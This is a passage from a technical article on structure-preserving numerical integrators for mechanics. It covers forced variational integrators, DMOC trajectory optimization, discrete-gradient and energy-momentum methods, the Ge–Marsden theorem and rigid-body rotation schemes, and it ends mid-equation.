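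The theorem applies only where $L_d$ has a symmetry. Uniform gravity makes the energy depend on height, so vertical momentum correctly changes by the weight times the time step at each step. Horizontal shifts and rotations about a vertical axis still leave $L_d$ unchanged. Rough ground breaks these remaining symmetries. A flat, frictionless floor preserves them, but the impacts themselves need a variational collision scheme.

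An $L_d$ can also lack a symmetry that the real system has. In polar coordinates, a free particle has kinetic energy $\tfrac12m(\dot r^2 + r^2\dot\varphi^2)$. Suppose we build $L_d$ from the average of the two radii and the differences in radius and angle. Adding the same angle to both endpoints leaves $L_d$ unchanged, so angular momentum stays constant. But shifting both endpoints sideways changes $L_d$, because it doesn't depend only on the straight-line distance between them. The simulated particle's linear momentum therefore doesn't stay constant, even though no force acts on it.

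Rotating bodies need particular care, and a method that resembles a variational integrator may not behave like one. Bou-Rabee, Ortolan and Saccon (2010), in *A counterexample showing the semi-explicit Lie-Newmark algorithm is not variational*, found a steady energy drift in one such rigid-body integrator and none in its variational counterpart.

### Adding motors and friction

Motors and friction have no potential energy, so they do not fit into $L$. Mechanics handles them with the Lagrange–d'Alembert principle, which adds to the change in the action the work that the force would do if the path moved slightly. The discrete version divides the force's impulse over a step into a part $F_k^-$ at the start and a part $F_k^+$ at the end, where an impulse is a force multiplied by the time for which it acts. The equation for the next position becomes

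$$D_1L_d(q_k,q_{k+1}) + F_k^- = -\bigl[D_2L_d(q_{k-1},q_k) + F_{k-1}^+\bigr],$$

and the momenta become $p_k = -D_1L_d - F_k^-$ and $p_{k+1} = D_2L_d + F_k^+$. Repeating the Noether argument with these gives

$$p_{k+1}\cdot\xi_{k+1} - p_k\cdot\xi_k = F_k^-\cdot\xi_k + F_k^+\cdot\xi_{k+1}.$$

If the discrete Lagrangian $L_d$ has a symmetry, the corresponding momentum changes by exactly the impulse that the modelled forces supply. For example, the motors of a robot floating in space push its parts against each other with equal and opposite forces. These forces supply no net linear impulse, so no sequence of motor commands can set the robot's centre of mass moving.

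Symplecticity does not survive friction, and should not, because real friction shrinks areas in the position-momentum plane. The modified Hamiltonian goes with it, and no equally general result replaces it for energy. In special cases the energy account still comes out right. Take the spring with the implicit midpoint rule and a friction force $-c\dot q$, and give half of its impulse to each end of the step. The energy then falls by

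$$\frac{c\,(q_{k+1}-q_k)^2}{h}$$

per step, which is exactly the friction's power at the average velocity, multiplied by $h$. As with the frictionless spring, this depends on the energy being quadratic. For any other potential there is a mismatch, roughly proportional to the cube of the distance moved in the step.

Small mismatches are often acceptable. West simulated a weakly damped system with a second-order variational method and with RK4, and checked both against a very accurate solution. The variational method followed the true rate of energy loss, while RK4 did not, despite its higher order. *Geometric, Variational Integrators for Computer Animation* (Kharevych, Weiwei and colleagues, 2006) recommends such methods to animators partly because the energy behaves well with friction and outside forces. West expects the benefit mainly where these forces are weak, as with the thrust of a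 low-power spacecraft engine, and little benefit where they dominate the motion. Many walking robots are closer to the second case.

### What a step costs

With a constant mass, the trapezoidal $L_d$ gives an explicit step. A robot arm is harder because programs usually describe it by its joint angles, and its inertia depends on those angles: an outstretched arm resists swinging more than a folded one. A matrix $M(q)$ then takes the place of the mass. With $\bar q$ for the average position and $\bar v = (q_{k+1}-q_k)/h$, the midpoint $L_d$ gives

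$$p_k = M(\bar q)\,\bar v - \frac h2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}(\bar q,\bar v).$$

The unknown $q_{k+1}$ now appears in both $M$ and $\bar v$, so the program has to find it by iteration. Newton's method starts from a guess, computes how far the equation is from holding, and corrects the guess with the inverse of a matrix of derivatives. For a robot with $n$ joints, the computation with this matrix grows as $n^3$.

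Lee, Liu and colleagues (2016) reduced the work per iteration to a multiple of $n$ in *A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems*. They treat the error in the equation as a leftover impulse at each joint. One pass from the base of the robot to its tips computes the velocities that the guess implies, and a pass back adds up the impulses. To correct the guess, the program applies the opposite impulses and computes how the joints respond, using a standard algorithm that also takes time proportional to $n$. In effect, $hM^{-1}$ replaces Newton's inverse matrix. The correction is less precise, so a step took 5.7 iterations on average instead of 4, but each iteration takes much less computation.

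They timed 10,000 steps of one millisecond on chains of hinged bodies. With everything else equal, the new way of evaluating the equation was 15 times faster than an earlier variational algorithm for 10 joints and 32 times faster for 100. The new correction gave speed-ups of 3.8 times for 10 joints and 53 times for 100. On an unpowered chain of 10 bodies swinging under gravity, the variational method lost no energy, while semi-implicit Euler, which is not guaranteed to preserve area in joint angles, did.

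The timings compare variational methods only with one another. An ordinary semi-implicit step computes the accelerations once, whereas the variational step does similar work in each of its five or six iterations. The extra computation is justified only if the method allows larger steps or behaves better over long runs. The algorithm also leaves out contacts and closed loops of linked bodies. *Linear-Time Variational Integrators in Maximal Coordinates* (2020) handles loops by giving every body its own full set of coordinates and imposing the joints as constraints.

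Variational integrators can also reach higher order for systems with changing inertia. Rojas-Quintero, Dubois and Jourdan (2025), in *Simpson Variational Integrator for Nonlinear Systems*, estimate the action with Simpson's rule, which weights the start, middle and end of the step in the ratio 1:4:1. The middle position becomes an extra unknown, and the method has order 4. They tested it on the Lagrange top, a symmetric top spinning on a fixed tip. The top's Lagrangian depends on how far it leans, but not on the direction of the lean or the angle of spin, so two angular momenta should stay constant. Both the Simpson method and the midpoint rule preserved them.

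With 20 steps for each nod of the top, the largest relative errors were:

| Method | Energy, 1 nod | Energy, 1,000 nods | Angle of lean, 10 nods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit midpoint | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 322% |
| RK4 | $6.7\times10^{-7}$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | 9.3% |
| Simpson | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.16% |

The midpoint rule kept the energy within one part in 100,000 and the two momenta exactly, but the angle it computed was useless after ten nods. As with the spring, conserving these quantities does not make the timing accurate. On a double pendulum with a step of 0.04 seconds, the Simpson method's energy error was still about one part in 100,000 after 10,000 seconds, while RK4's had reached 29%. These comparisons use equal step sizes, but a Simpson step solves for three sets of unknowns by Newton's method, so its advantage over RK4 would be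 smaller at equal computing time.

### Optimizing a whole trajectory

An optimal control problem asks for the forces that take a system from one state to another while minimizing a quantity such as fuel use. According to West, discrete variational mechanics originated in the optimal control literature of the 1960s. *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control* (Junge, Marsden and Ober-Blöbaum, 2005) applied it to optimal control problems with a method now known as DMOC.

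In DMOC, a standard solver adjusts all the positions $q_0,\dots,q_N$ and all the control forces together. The forced discrete Euler–Lagrange equations are constraints, one for each interior time, and two more constraints match the momenta at the ends to the required velocities. The solver may start from a path that no real system could follow, but its final solution must satisfy every constraint, and therefore the momentum balance for every step.

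If a shift or rotation leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, the final momentum equals the initial momentum plus the total impulse from the controls, at any step size. The solver therefore can't save fuel by choosing a path on which integration error supplies some of the momentum. A longer paper with the same title, *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control* (2008), points out that minimizing control effort is meaningful only if the system responds exactly according to the control forces. The published version, *Discrete mechanics and optimal control* (2010), proves that the solutions converge to the true optimum as the step shrinks. Energy has no such exact balance, so at large steps a solver could still gain from the energy error.

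In one example from the 2005 paper, a satellite with a weak, continuous thruster has to move from a circular orbit of radius 5 to one of radius 6, in arbitrary units, in a fixed time and after one or two revolutions. The goal is to minimize the integral of the squared thrust. Angular momentum on a circular orbit is proportional to the square root of the radius, so the thruster has to raise it by 9.5%. The discrete Lagrangian uses the midpoint rule in polar coordinates and does not change when the angles at the start and end of a time step increase equally, so the thrust in every solution has to supply exactly this increase in angular momentum.

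Junge and colleagues solved the problem with different numbers of time points, up to 50 for one revolution and 100 for two. They also solved it after discretizing the equations of motion with Euler's method and with the ordinary midpoint rule.

- With the variational constraints, the computed cost was almost the same at all step sizes, even very large ones. With Euler's method it depended strongly on the step and only approached that value as the number of points grew.
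- They then fed each computed thrust into an accurate simulation, using RK4 with a very small step. With the variational constraints the satellite ended within about 0.4 units of the required final state, whereas with Euler's method it could miss by several units.
- The ordinary midpoint rule did almost as well as the variational method on both counts.

A good conventional discretization would have been nearly as accurate. The variational version's clearer advantage is that its optimization problem is half the size, because it has no separate unknowns for the velocities. Like other methods that use a local solver, it may find only a local optimum, and the result depends on the initial guess. This matters more in the paper's other example, where hovercraft must form a triangle or hexagon and any craft may take any corner.

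Variational simulators have since been used to plan motions for real robots. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics*, derived the motion of an eel-like robot and the water around it from a single discrete action. They used the simulator's gradients to optimize a fast 90-degree escape turn, which the real robot then performed. The same commands produced little sideways movement in a simulator that models water as particles, but the two simulators treat the fluid entirely differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the integrator alone. The paper describes variational integrators as still unconventional in physics simulation, partly because they store positions without velocities.

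### VIMPPI: planning with fewer, larger steps

In *VIMPPI*, Alentev, Kozlov and colleagues (2025) used a variational step in a controller that has to plan while the robot moves. The controller, a form of model predictive path integral control (MPPI), keeps a plan for the next 20 motor commands. At each update, it makes 4,096 copies of the plan with random noise added, simulates them all, and shifts the plan towards the copies with the lowest cost. It then applies the first command and starts again, 500 to 700 times a second.

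Computing time limits the number of simulated steps, so how far ahead the controller can plan depends on the step size. The developers say that MPPI normally needs steps of 0.001 to 0.005 seconds with explicit Euler. Their variational integrator uses steps of 0.02 seconds, so 20 steps cover 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1 or less. It uses the midpoint $L_d$ and takes an explicit Euler step as the initial guess for the next position. It then applies only one Newton-type correction, because they found that further corrections changed almost nothing.

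The task was to swing up a two-link pendulum with one motor and keep it upright despite random disturbances. The motor is at the first joint in the pendubot and at the second in the acrobot, which makes the acrobot harder to control. Each controller had 20 runs. To isolate the effect of the integrator, the team also ran MPPI with an explicit integrator and two implicit ones under the same planning conditions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the time upright, in seconds.

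| Controller | Pendubot | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI, variational (VIMPPI) | 47.6 ± 1.1 | 38.6 ± 2.5 |
| MPPI, explicit | 36.4 ± 11.3 | 27.2 ± 3.4 |
| MPPI, implicit | 21.6 ± 9.4 | 17.7 ± 7.1 |
| MPPI, faster implicit variant | 9.2 ± 6.9 | 22.0 ± 3.3 |
| AR-EAPO (reinforcement learning) | 39.5 ± 2.5 | 21.4 ± 2.1 |

Changing the integrator made a difference of at least 11 seconds on either machine, but long-run conservation is unlikely to be the reason. Each simulated plan lasts only 0.4 seconds before the controller discards it and starts from a newly measured state, and with one correction per step the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation holds only approximately. The midpoint $L_d$ also gives second-order accuracy, which explicit Euler lacks, and this alone could account for much of the gain at such large steps. The experiment did not include a second-order method that is not symplectic,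 run with the same step and horizon, which would have separated the two explanations.

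## Integrators that conserve energy exactly

With a symplectic integrator, the true energy fluctuates within a narrow band. Other integrators conserve energy exactly at each step, for any smooth energy function. They are generally not symplectic, and a theorem from 1988 shows why a method can rarely be symplectic and also conserve energy exactly.

### Discrete gradients

If we collect all the positions and momenta into one vector $y$, Hamilton's equations become $\dot y = J\nabla H(y)$, where $\nabla H$ is the gradient of the energy $H$, the vector of its partial derivatives. The matrix $J$ swaps the position and momentum parts and changes the sign of one of them. As a result, $a\cdot Ja = 0$ for every vector $a$, so the state moves at right angles to the energy gradient and the energy stays constant.

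A discrete gradient $\overline\nabla H(y,y')$ is a substitute for the gradient that depends on both the old state $y$ and the new state $y'$. It has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\overline\nabla H(y,y')\cdot(y'-y) = H(y')-H(y), \qquad \overline\nabla H(y,y) = \nabla H(y).$$

The left condition makes the energy difference come out exactly, and the right one ensures that the method approximates the correct equations as the step shrinks. The step is $y' = y + hJ\,\overline\nabla H(y,y')$, and the energy proof takes three lines:

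$$\begin{aligned} H(y')-H(y) &= \overline\nabla H\cdot(y'-y)\\ &= h\,\overline\nabla H\cdot J\,\overline\nabla H\\ &= 0. \end{aligned}$$

This calculation does not require a small $h$. When the equations include inputs and damping, it gives a discrete power balance, as in *Energy-Consistent Splitting and Decomposition Approaches for Coupled port-Hamiltonian ODEs* (2026).

With more than one variable, many formulas satisfy the two conditions, because the left one fixes only the component along the step. Gonzalez (1996), in *Time integration and discrete Hamiltonian systems*, took the ordinary gradient at the midpoint $\bar y = (y+y')/2$ and corrected just that component:

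$$\overline\nabla H = \nabla H(\bar y) + \frac{H(y')-H(y)-\nabla H(\bar y)\cdot(y'-y)}{|y'-y|^2}\,(y'-y).$$

*Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* (2025) points out that the correction is zero when the energy is quadratic. The method then reduces to the implicit midpoint rule, which is why that rule conserves the energy of an ordinary spring.

The average vector field method averages the gradient along the straight line from the old state to the new one:

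$$\overline\nabla H = \int_0^1 \nabla H\bigl((1-\xi)y+\xi y'\bigr)\,d\xi.$$

It satisfies the left condition because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. *On conjugate B-series and their geometric structure* (Celledoni, McLachlan and colleagues, 2010) credits Quispel and McLaren with observing that this method conserves energy, and notes that the integral can be worked out in advance for many Hamiltonian systems. Both formulas give second-order methods. *Higher order discrete gradient method by the discontinuous Galerkin time-stepping method* (2023) constructs higher-order versions that still conserve energy.

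### One step of a quartic spring

Take a unit mass on a spring with potential energy $V = q^4/4$, so that the force is $-q^3$. The kinetic energy is quadratic, and the midpoint treatment is enough for it. For the potential energy, the left condition leaves only one possibility, the difference quotient

$$\frac{V(q')-V(q)}{q'-q} = \frac{q'^3+q'^2q+q'q^2+q^3}{4}.$$

Averaging $q^3$ along the segment gives the same expression. The step is therefore

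$$q' = q + h\,\frac{p+p'}{2}, \qquad p' = p - h\,\frac{q'^3+q'^2q+q'q^2+q^3}{4}.$$

The motion starts from rest at $q = 1$, where the energy is 0.25, and the step is deliberately large, $h = 0.5$. Eliminating $p'$ leaves the cubic equation $q'^3+q'^2+33q'-31=0$, whose only real root is 0.8936. The table compares the result with the exact motion and two other methods.

| | Position | Momentum | Energy |
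|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 0.8823 | −0.4439 | 0.2500 |
| Discrete gradient | 0.8936 | −0.4257 | 0.2500 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.8939 | −0.4245 | 0.2497 |
| Explicit Euler, then projection | 0.8836 | −0.4418 | 0.2500 |

The discrete gradient step conserves the energy, but it is hardly more accurate than the midpoint rule. The real mass reaches the computed state after 0.474 time units, so the simulation is already about 5% behind. With one position and one momentum, a curve of constant energy is also the path of the motion, so a simulation that moves along the curve can only get the timing wrong. With more variables, a state can have the right energy and still be far from the true path.

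### Keeping angular momentum as well

Marsden's *Lectures on Mechanics* warns that some standard energy-conserving methods conserve momentum poorly. In a simulation of a flexible rod that is free to vibrate and rotate, the rotation may almost stop after a few cycles even though the total energy is right. The discrete gradients above can cause such errors. When applied directly to the positions of two particles joined by a spring, they give a force that need not point along the average separation of the particles, so the pair can exert a net torque on itself.

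The remedy is to use a quantity that does not change under rotation. Let $d$ be the vector from the second particle to the first, let $s = |d|^2$, and write the spring's energy as $W(s)$. Over a step from $d$ to $d'$, apply to the first particle the force

$$F = -\frac{W(s')-W(s)}{s'-s}\,(d+d'),$$

and apply $-F$ to the second. If $s' = s$, the derivative $W'(s)$ replaces the quotient. Each particle moves with the average of its old and new velocities.

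The force does work $F\cdot(d'-d)$ on the pair. Since $(d+d')\cdot(d'-d) = s'-s$, this work exactly equals the energy the spring loses. The total angular momentum changes by $h\,\bar d\times F$, where $\bar d = (d+d')/2$. This change is zero because $F$ is parallel to $\bar d$. Linear momentum stays constant because the two forces are opposite.

Methods that conserve both quantities are called energy-momentum methods, and engineers developed them largely for elastic structures such as rods and shells. In an elastic solid, the strain takes the place of $s$. It measures how the squared distances between neighbouring points have changed, so rotating the whole body does not change it. Gonzalez's 1996 paper covers the general case, with momenta that arise from shifts, rotations and other affine symmetries.

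In *Exact energy-momentum conserving algorithms and symplectic schemes for nonlinear dynamics*, Simo, Tarnow and Wong (1992) instead started from steps that already conserve angular momentum and adjusted them to reach the right energy. According to *Lectures on Mechanics*, the adjustment is a line search, meaning a search for a single number, and adds almost no computation. Simo, Tarnow and Wong also proved that the implicit members of the Newmark family, then perhaps the most common methods in nonlinear structural dynamics, do not conserve momentum.

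Exact energy conservation is appealing largely because of the stability it can provide. If every large state has a large energy, a step that keeps the energy constant also keeps the state bounded, however stiff the structure. Lewis and Simo (1994), in *Conserving Algorithms for the Dynamics of Hamiltonian Systems on Lie Groups*, describe exact energy conservation as a strong form of unconditional stability.

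### Projecting back to the energy surface

A simpler approach is to take a step with any integrator and then correct the energy. If the step ends at $\tilde y$, the program moves along the energy gradient from there,

$$y' = \tilde y + \lambda\nabla H(\tilde y),$$

and chooses the number $\lambda$ so that $H(y') = H(y)$. This is one equation with one unknown, whereas a discrete gradient step has as many unknowns as the system has variables. It also works well for the quartic spring. Explicit Euler raises the energy from 0.25 to 0.375 in one step, but after projection its state is closer to the exact motion than that of the discrete gradient method.

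In larger systems, the correction can cause other errors. The projection changes each particle's momentum by $\lambda$ times that particle's velocity. Suppose two masses on a spring drift through space while they vibrate. If the integrator gets the vibration slightly wrong, the projection corrects the energy partly by changing the drift, even though no outside force acts on the pair. To prevent this, the program has to project onto the correct total momentum as well.

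Tupper notes that a step-and-project method may link independent systems, even if the underlying step treats them separately. If one simulation contains two separate pendulums, their total energy determines $\lambda$, so an error in one pendulum alters the motion of the other. Gonzalez's formula has the same weakness when applied to the whole simulation at once, because its correction also uses the total energy. The average vector field method conserves the energy of each pendulum separately.

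*Discrete gradient methods for preserving a first integral* (2013) shows that one choice of discrete gradient step is equivalent to a projection method.

### The Ge–Marsden theorem

Ge and Marsden showed that if a system conserves only its energy and functions of that energy, a symplectic integrator that conserves the energy exactly at every small step size follows the exact trajectory and can err only in timing. Some systems also have conserved quantities that come from symmetries, such as angular momentum. If the integrator conserves these too, one first uses them to eliminate variables, and the theorem then applies to the motion in the remaining variables.

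The argument uses the modified Hamiltonian $\tilde H$, whose exact motion passes through the computed points.

1. The integrator conserves $H$, so $H$ is constant along the motion that $\tilde H$ generates. In symbols, $\nabla H\cdot J\nabla\tilde H = 0$.
2. Swapping $H$ and $\tilde H$ only changes the sign of this expression, so $\tilde H$ is also constant along the true motion.
3. The true motion conserves only functions of the energy, and therefore $\tilde H = \varphi(H)$ for some function $\varphi$.
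4. The chain rule gives $J\nabla\tilde H = \varphi'(H)\,J\nabla H$. The simulated state moves in the true direction at $\varphi'(H)$ times the true speed, and this factor is the same everywhere on the trajectory.

A method with these properties would solve the equations exactly, apart from a rescaling of time, which is far more than a general-purpose integrator can do. Chartier, Faou and Murua (2006), in *An algebraic approach to invariant preserving integrators*, reached the same conclusion without assuming anything about a particular system's other conserved quantities. They considered methods that have a B-series, as all Runge–Kutta methods do. A B-series is an expansion in powers of $h$ built from the right-hand side of the equation and its derivatives. If such a method is symplectic and conserves energy for every Hamiltonian system, it produces the exact motion with rescaled time.

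With one position and one momentum, a more visual proof uses the thin strip between two nearby curves of constant energy, $E$ and $E + \delta E$. The true motion carries states along this strip, and the part they take a time $\tau$ to travel through has area $\tau\,\delta E$. An integrator that conserves both energy and area maps each piece of the strip to another piece with the same area, which therefore takes the same time to travel through. So the integrator moves every state on a given energy curve ahead by the same amount of time.

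The method fails this test on the quartic spring. At the same energy, a step of 0.5 covers 0.474 units of true time from the turning point and 0.499 from the centre. Because these times differ, the method cannot preserve area as well as energy.

Tupper showed that no practical integrator conserves both energy and area for every system with one position and one momentum. This sharper result covers implicit methods and projection, but not methods that need an exact integral, such as the average vector field method for a general energy. The quartic spring shows that the average vector field method does not preserve area either.

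Tupper proved the same for systems with more positions, provided the integrator satisfies either of two reasonable conditions. The first is that a variable stays fixed if the energy depends on neither it nor its partner. The second is that the integrator treats identical, unconnected systems separately and in the same way. Under either condition, an integrator for the larger system would also provide one for a single position and momentum, and no such integrator can exist.

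Lewis and Simo give the example of a pendulum that can swing in any direction under uniform gravity, where the choice of coordinates determines which properties the implicit midpoint rule preserves. If the program describes the pendulum's position by a vector in space, the rule preserves its length, energy and angular momentum about the vertical, but is not symplectic. With two angles as coordinates, the rule is symplectic and still preserves the angular momentum, but not the energy.

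### Ways around the theorem

Some systems are simple enough for an integrator to trace their exact paths. A rigid body that spins with no torque on it conserves its energy and all three components of its angular momentum, so it is integrable. Lewis and Simo constructed an integrator for this case that conserves both and is also symplectic. As expected from the theorem, its result differs from the exact motion only in timing.

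This did not extend to a rigid body in a gravitational field, which is not integrable in general. Among the momentum-conserving midpoint methods that Lewis and Simo examined, a symplectic step conserves the kinetic energy instead of the total energy and does not approximate the right equations. They also found a second-order method that conserves the total energy and the angular momentum, but it is not symplectic.

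In *Symplectic-energy-momentum preserving variational integrators*, Kane, Marsden and Ortiz instead let the step size vary by treating time as another coordinate in the discrete action. Each step then has one more unknown, its length, and one more equation, which requires the discrete energy to stay constant. For the trapezoidal discrete Lagrangian, this energy is the kinetic energy at the average velocity over the step plus the average of the potential energies at its two ends. It is close but not equal to the true energy of the computed states.

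Shibberu (2018), in *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?*, disputes that the method avoids the theorem by varying the step size, because a variable-step symplectic method becomes a fixed-step one when time is treated as a coordinate. Shibberu's version conserves energy exactly at the midpoint of every step but not at the computed states, so it does not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

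The more serious practical problem is that the equations may have no solution. In Shibberu's version, each step is a straight line tangent to the energy curve at the line's midpoint. For a pendulum that swings back and forth, the curve is a convex oval. A state just outside it has two tangents, one for the step forward in time and one for the step back. The starting state therefore determines the step size, and the user cannot choose it freely. For a pendulum that turns over the top, the curve is a wave. Where the wave's bend reverses, a computed state can lie on the wrong side of the curve, and there may be no tangent nearby. Shibberu proved that from some states the equations have no solution even for arbitrarily small steps. Additional solutions can also appear close to such places, and the computed trajectory then branches.

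A slightly weaker requirement than symplecticity is that a method become symplectic after a change of variables. Chartier and colleagues showed that a suitable change of variables turns every symplectic B-series method into one that conserves energy exactly, at least as a formal series. Celledoni and colleagues found energy-conserving series that become symplectic under a change of variables and are not just the exact motion with different timing. These series share the long-run behaviour of symplectic methods, but not every series corresponds to a method that a program can run.

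### Right energy, wrong motion

The choice between Störmer–Verlet and a discrete gradient method depends on the step size and the length of the run. Störmer–Verlet needs one force calculation per step and keeps its energy error bounded, which is usually enough when steps are small compared with the period of the fastest vibration. A discrete gradient step requires an iterative solve and conserves energy only to the accuracy of that solve. The extra computation is easier to justify for a stiff structure, where an explicit method would need tiny steps to remain stable.

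Some energy-conserving integrators do not need an implicit solve. In *Exactly Conservative Integrators*, Shadwick, Bowman and Morrison built explicit methods that conserve nonlinear invariants exactly, and applied them to planetary orbits and a predator-prey model. Other methods store an auxiliary variable, typically the square root of the potential energy, so that the total energy becomes quadratic and easier to conserve. *A Unified Discrete Gradient-SAV Framework for Structure-Preserving Integration* (2026) connects these methods with discrete gradients. Some auxiliary-variable methods are explicit, but they conserve a modified energy that can move away from the true energy.

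The energy stays exact even when the step is far too large to follow the motion, so an energy check cannot detect the error. The quartic spring, released from $q = 1$, takes about 7.4 time units per oscillation. With $h = 100$, the discrete gradient step has exactly one solution, which puts the mass at $-0.999$, almost at the opposite turning point. The next step brings it back to about $0.997$, so the simulated oscillation takes about 200 time units.

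A hill gives a worse result. Let $V = -q^2/2$ and release a unit mass from rest at $q = 1$, on the right-hand slope. Its energy is $-0.5$, while the top of the hill is at zero, so the mass can never cross. The energy is quadratic, and the discrete gradient step is again the midpoint rule, which gives

$$\left(1-\frac{h^2}{4}\right)q' = 1+\frac{h^2}{4}.$$

For $h < 2$, the mass moves down the right-hand slope, as it should. At $h = 2$ the equation has no solution. At $h = 3$ it has exactly one, which puts the mass at $q' = -2.6$ with momentum $-2.4$. The energy is still exactly $-0.5$, but the mass is on the other side of a hill it did not have the energy to climb.

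## Spinning bodies and integrators that respect rotation

The kinetic energy of a spinning body is quadratic in its angular velocity, so the implicit midpoint rule conserves it exactly, as it does for a spring. Many physics engines have instead used explicit steps, each of which adds energy unless the axis of rotation is steady, so a tumbling body spins faster and faster until the simulation breaks down.

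### Euler's equation and the gyroscopic torque

The angular velocity $\omega$ is a vector along the axis of rotation, and its length is the rate of turning in radians per second. A body's resistance to turning depends on the axis. A pencil, for example, is easier to spin about its length than end over end. The inertia tensor $I$, a symmetric $3\times3$ matrix, describes this resistance and relates angular velocity to angular momentum by $L = I\omega$. The rotational kinetic energy is $E = \tfrac12\,\omega\cdot I\omega$. Every body has three perpendicular principal axes. In coordinates along these axes, $I$ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the moments of inertia about those axes.

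In axes that turn with the body, $I$ is constant, and the motion follows Euler's equation,

$$I\dot\omega = -\,\omega\times I\omega + T,$$

where $T$ is the torque from outside. The other term, $-\omega\times I\omega$, is the gyroscopic torque. It appears because the axes are turning. Without outside torque, $L$ keeps a fixed direction in space, so from the body's point of view it swings round, and $\omega$ has to change with it. The term is zero if the body spins about a principal axis or has three equal moments of inertia.

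The gyroscopic torque is a cross product of $\omega$ and $L$, so it is perpendicular to both. It does no work because it is perpendicular to $\omega$, and it cannot change the magnitude of the angular momentum because it is perpendicular to $L$.

### Why an explicit step adds energy

An explicit step computes the angular acceleration $\alpha = -I^{-1}(\omega\times I\omega)$ from the present state and sets $\omega' = \omega + h\alpha$. The new energy is

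$$E' = E + h\,\omega\cdot I\alpha + \tfrac12h^2\,\alpha\cdot I\alpha.$$

The middle term is zero because the gyroscopic torque does no work. The last term, $\tfrac12h^2\,\alpha\cdot I\alpha$, is positive whenever $\alpha$ is not zero, so the step adds that much energy.

A body with $I = \mathrm{diag}(1,2,3)$ and initial $\omega = (10,10,10)$ rad/s has angular momentum $(10,20,30)$, gyroscopic torque $(-100,200,-100)$ and acceleration $(-100,100,-33.3)$. One step of $h = 0.01$ s raises its energy from 300 to 301.67, an increase of 0.56%, and the magnitude of its angular momentum by 0.21%.

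The growth speeds up, unlike the growth on a spring. The angular acceleration is proportional to $|\omega|^2$, so the fraction gained per step is proportional to $(h|\omega|)^2$, and doubling the spin rate quadruples that fraction.

Semi-implicit Euler does not help, because the gyroscopic torque depends on angular velocity, and the program still computes the torque from the old value. Working in the world's axes makes no difference either, because the step then turns the body about $\omega'$, which leaves the components of $\omega'$ along the body's axes unchanged.

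Even a nearly steady spin is affected. If the same body spins at a rate $\Omega$ about its third axis with a slight wobble, Euler's equation reduces to

$$\dot\omega_1 = -\Omega\,\omega_2, \qquad \dot\omega_2 = \Omega\,\omega_1.$$

The wobble follows the equation of a spring with angular frequency $\Omega$. The real wobble stays small, but explicit Euler makes the simulated one spiral outward. *Stability of rigid body motion* connects a scheme's ability to reproduce this kind of stability with exact conservation of energy and momentum.

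### Implicit Euler and the midpoint rule

Implicit Euler evaluates the gyroscopic torque at the new angular velocity:

$$I(\omega'-\omega) = -h\,\omega'\times I\omega'.$$

The right-hand side is perpendicular to $\omega'$, so $\omega'\cdot I(\omega'-\omega) = 0$, and the energy changes by

$$E'-E = -\tfrac12(\omega'-\omega)\cdot I(\omega'-\omega).$$

This is never positive. In the numerical example, the step loses 0.49% of the energy. The angular momentum shrinks too, by the same argument with $L'$ in place of $\omega'$.

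The implicit midpoint rule uses the average $\bar\omega = (\omega+\omega')/2$ on the right-hand side:

$$I(\omega'-\omega) = -h\,\bar\omega\times I\bar\omega.$$

Taking the dot product with $\bar\omega$ gives $E'-E = 0$, and taking it with $I\bar\omega$ gives $|L'|^2-|L|^2 = 0$. The method therefore conserves $E$ and $|L|$ exactly at any step size for which the program can solve the equation.

That solve can fail when a body spins fast. *Roblox's Motion of Spinning Bodies*, written for the game platform's developers, applies Newton's method to a midpoint rule and maps where it converges. The condition that guarantees convergence requires smaller steps when the angular momentum is larger or the body is less symmetric, so the program divides a step where necessary. Roblox itself uses a trapezoidal rule with similar energy behaviour, because Newton's method converges for it over a much wider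 range of spins.

### Why orientations cannot simply be added

A simulation also has to update the body's orientation, given by a rotation matrix $Q$. The columns of $Q$ are the body's axes in world coordinates, so they must keep length 1 and stay perpendicular. The rate of change of $Q$ is $Q\hat\omega$, where $\hat\omega$ is the matrix for which $\hat\omega v = \omega \times v$ for every vector $v$.

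An ordinary Euler step adds $hQ\hat\omega$ to $Q$, which moves each point of the body along the tangent to its circle instead of around the circle. The body therefore expands, with distances from the axis of rotation growing by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2|\omega|^2}$ per step, or 1.5% in the example.

Describing the orientation by three angles avoids the stretching, but the result of turns about different axes depends on their order, so adding their angles does not give the combined rotation. There are also singular orientations, near which even a moderate rotation can make the angles change arbitrarily fast.

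Lie group integrators multiply instead of adding. A Lie group is a smooth set of transformations in which any two combine to give another, and the rotations form one. The step from one orientation to the next is itself a rotation,

$$Q_{n+1} = Q_n\exp(h\hat\omega),$$

so $Q$ remains a rotation matrix, apart from rounding. The exponential map turns a rotation vector $v$, whose direction is the axis and whose length $a$ is the angle, into a rotation. Rodrigues' formula gives its effect on any vector $x$:

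$$\exp(\hat v)\,x = x + \frac{\sin a}{a}\,v\times x + \frac{1-\cos a}{a^2}\,v\times(v\times x).$$

Many programs store the orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that encode the axis and half the angle. They add the change over the step and rescale the result to length 1. The body then turns about the correct axis, but through $2\arctan(h|\omega|/2)$ instead of $h|\omega|$, the same timing error as the midpoint rule makes on a spring. This substitute for the exponential is called the Cayley map, and it takes less computation. It keeps the direction of the angular momentum in space exactly constant when combined with the midpoint rule and using $\bar\omega$ for the turn.

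### Lie–Newmark and Lie–Verlet

A valid orientation at every step does not guarantee good energy behaviour. The rigid-body integrator in which Bou-Rabee and colleagues found energy drift, Lie–Newmark, is a Lie group method, and so is its variational counterpart, Lie–Verlet. Both take half a step in angular velocity, turn the body with the Cayley map, and take another half-step. With $\tau$ for the torque that depends on the orientation, the two halves of Lie–Newmark are

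$$\omega_{k+1/2} = \omega_k + \tfrac h2I^{-1}\bigl[I\omega_k\times\omega_k + \tau(Q_k)\bigr],$$
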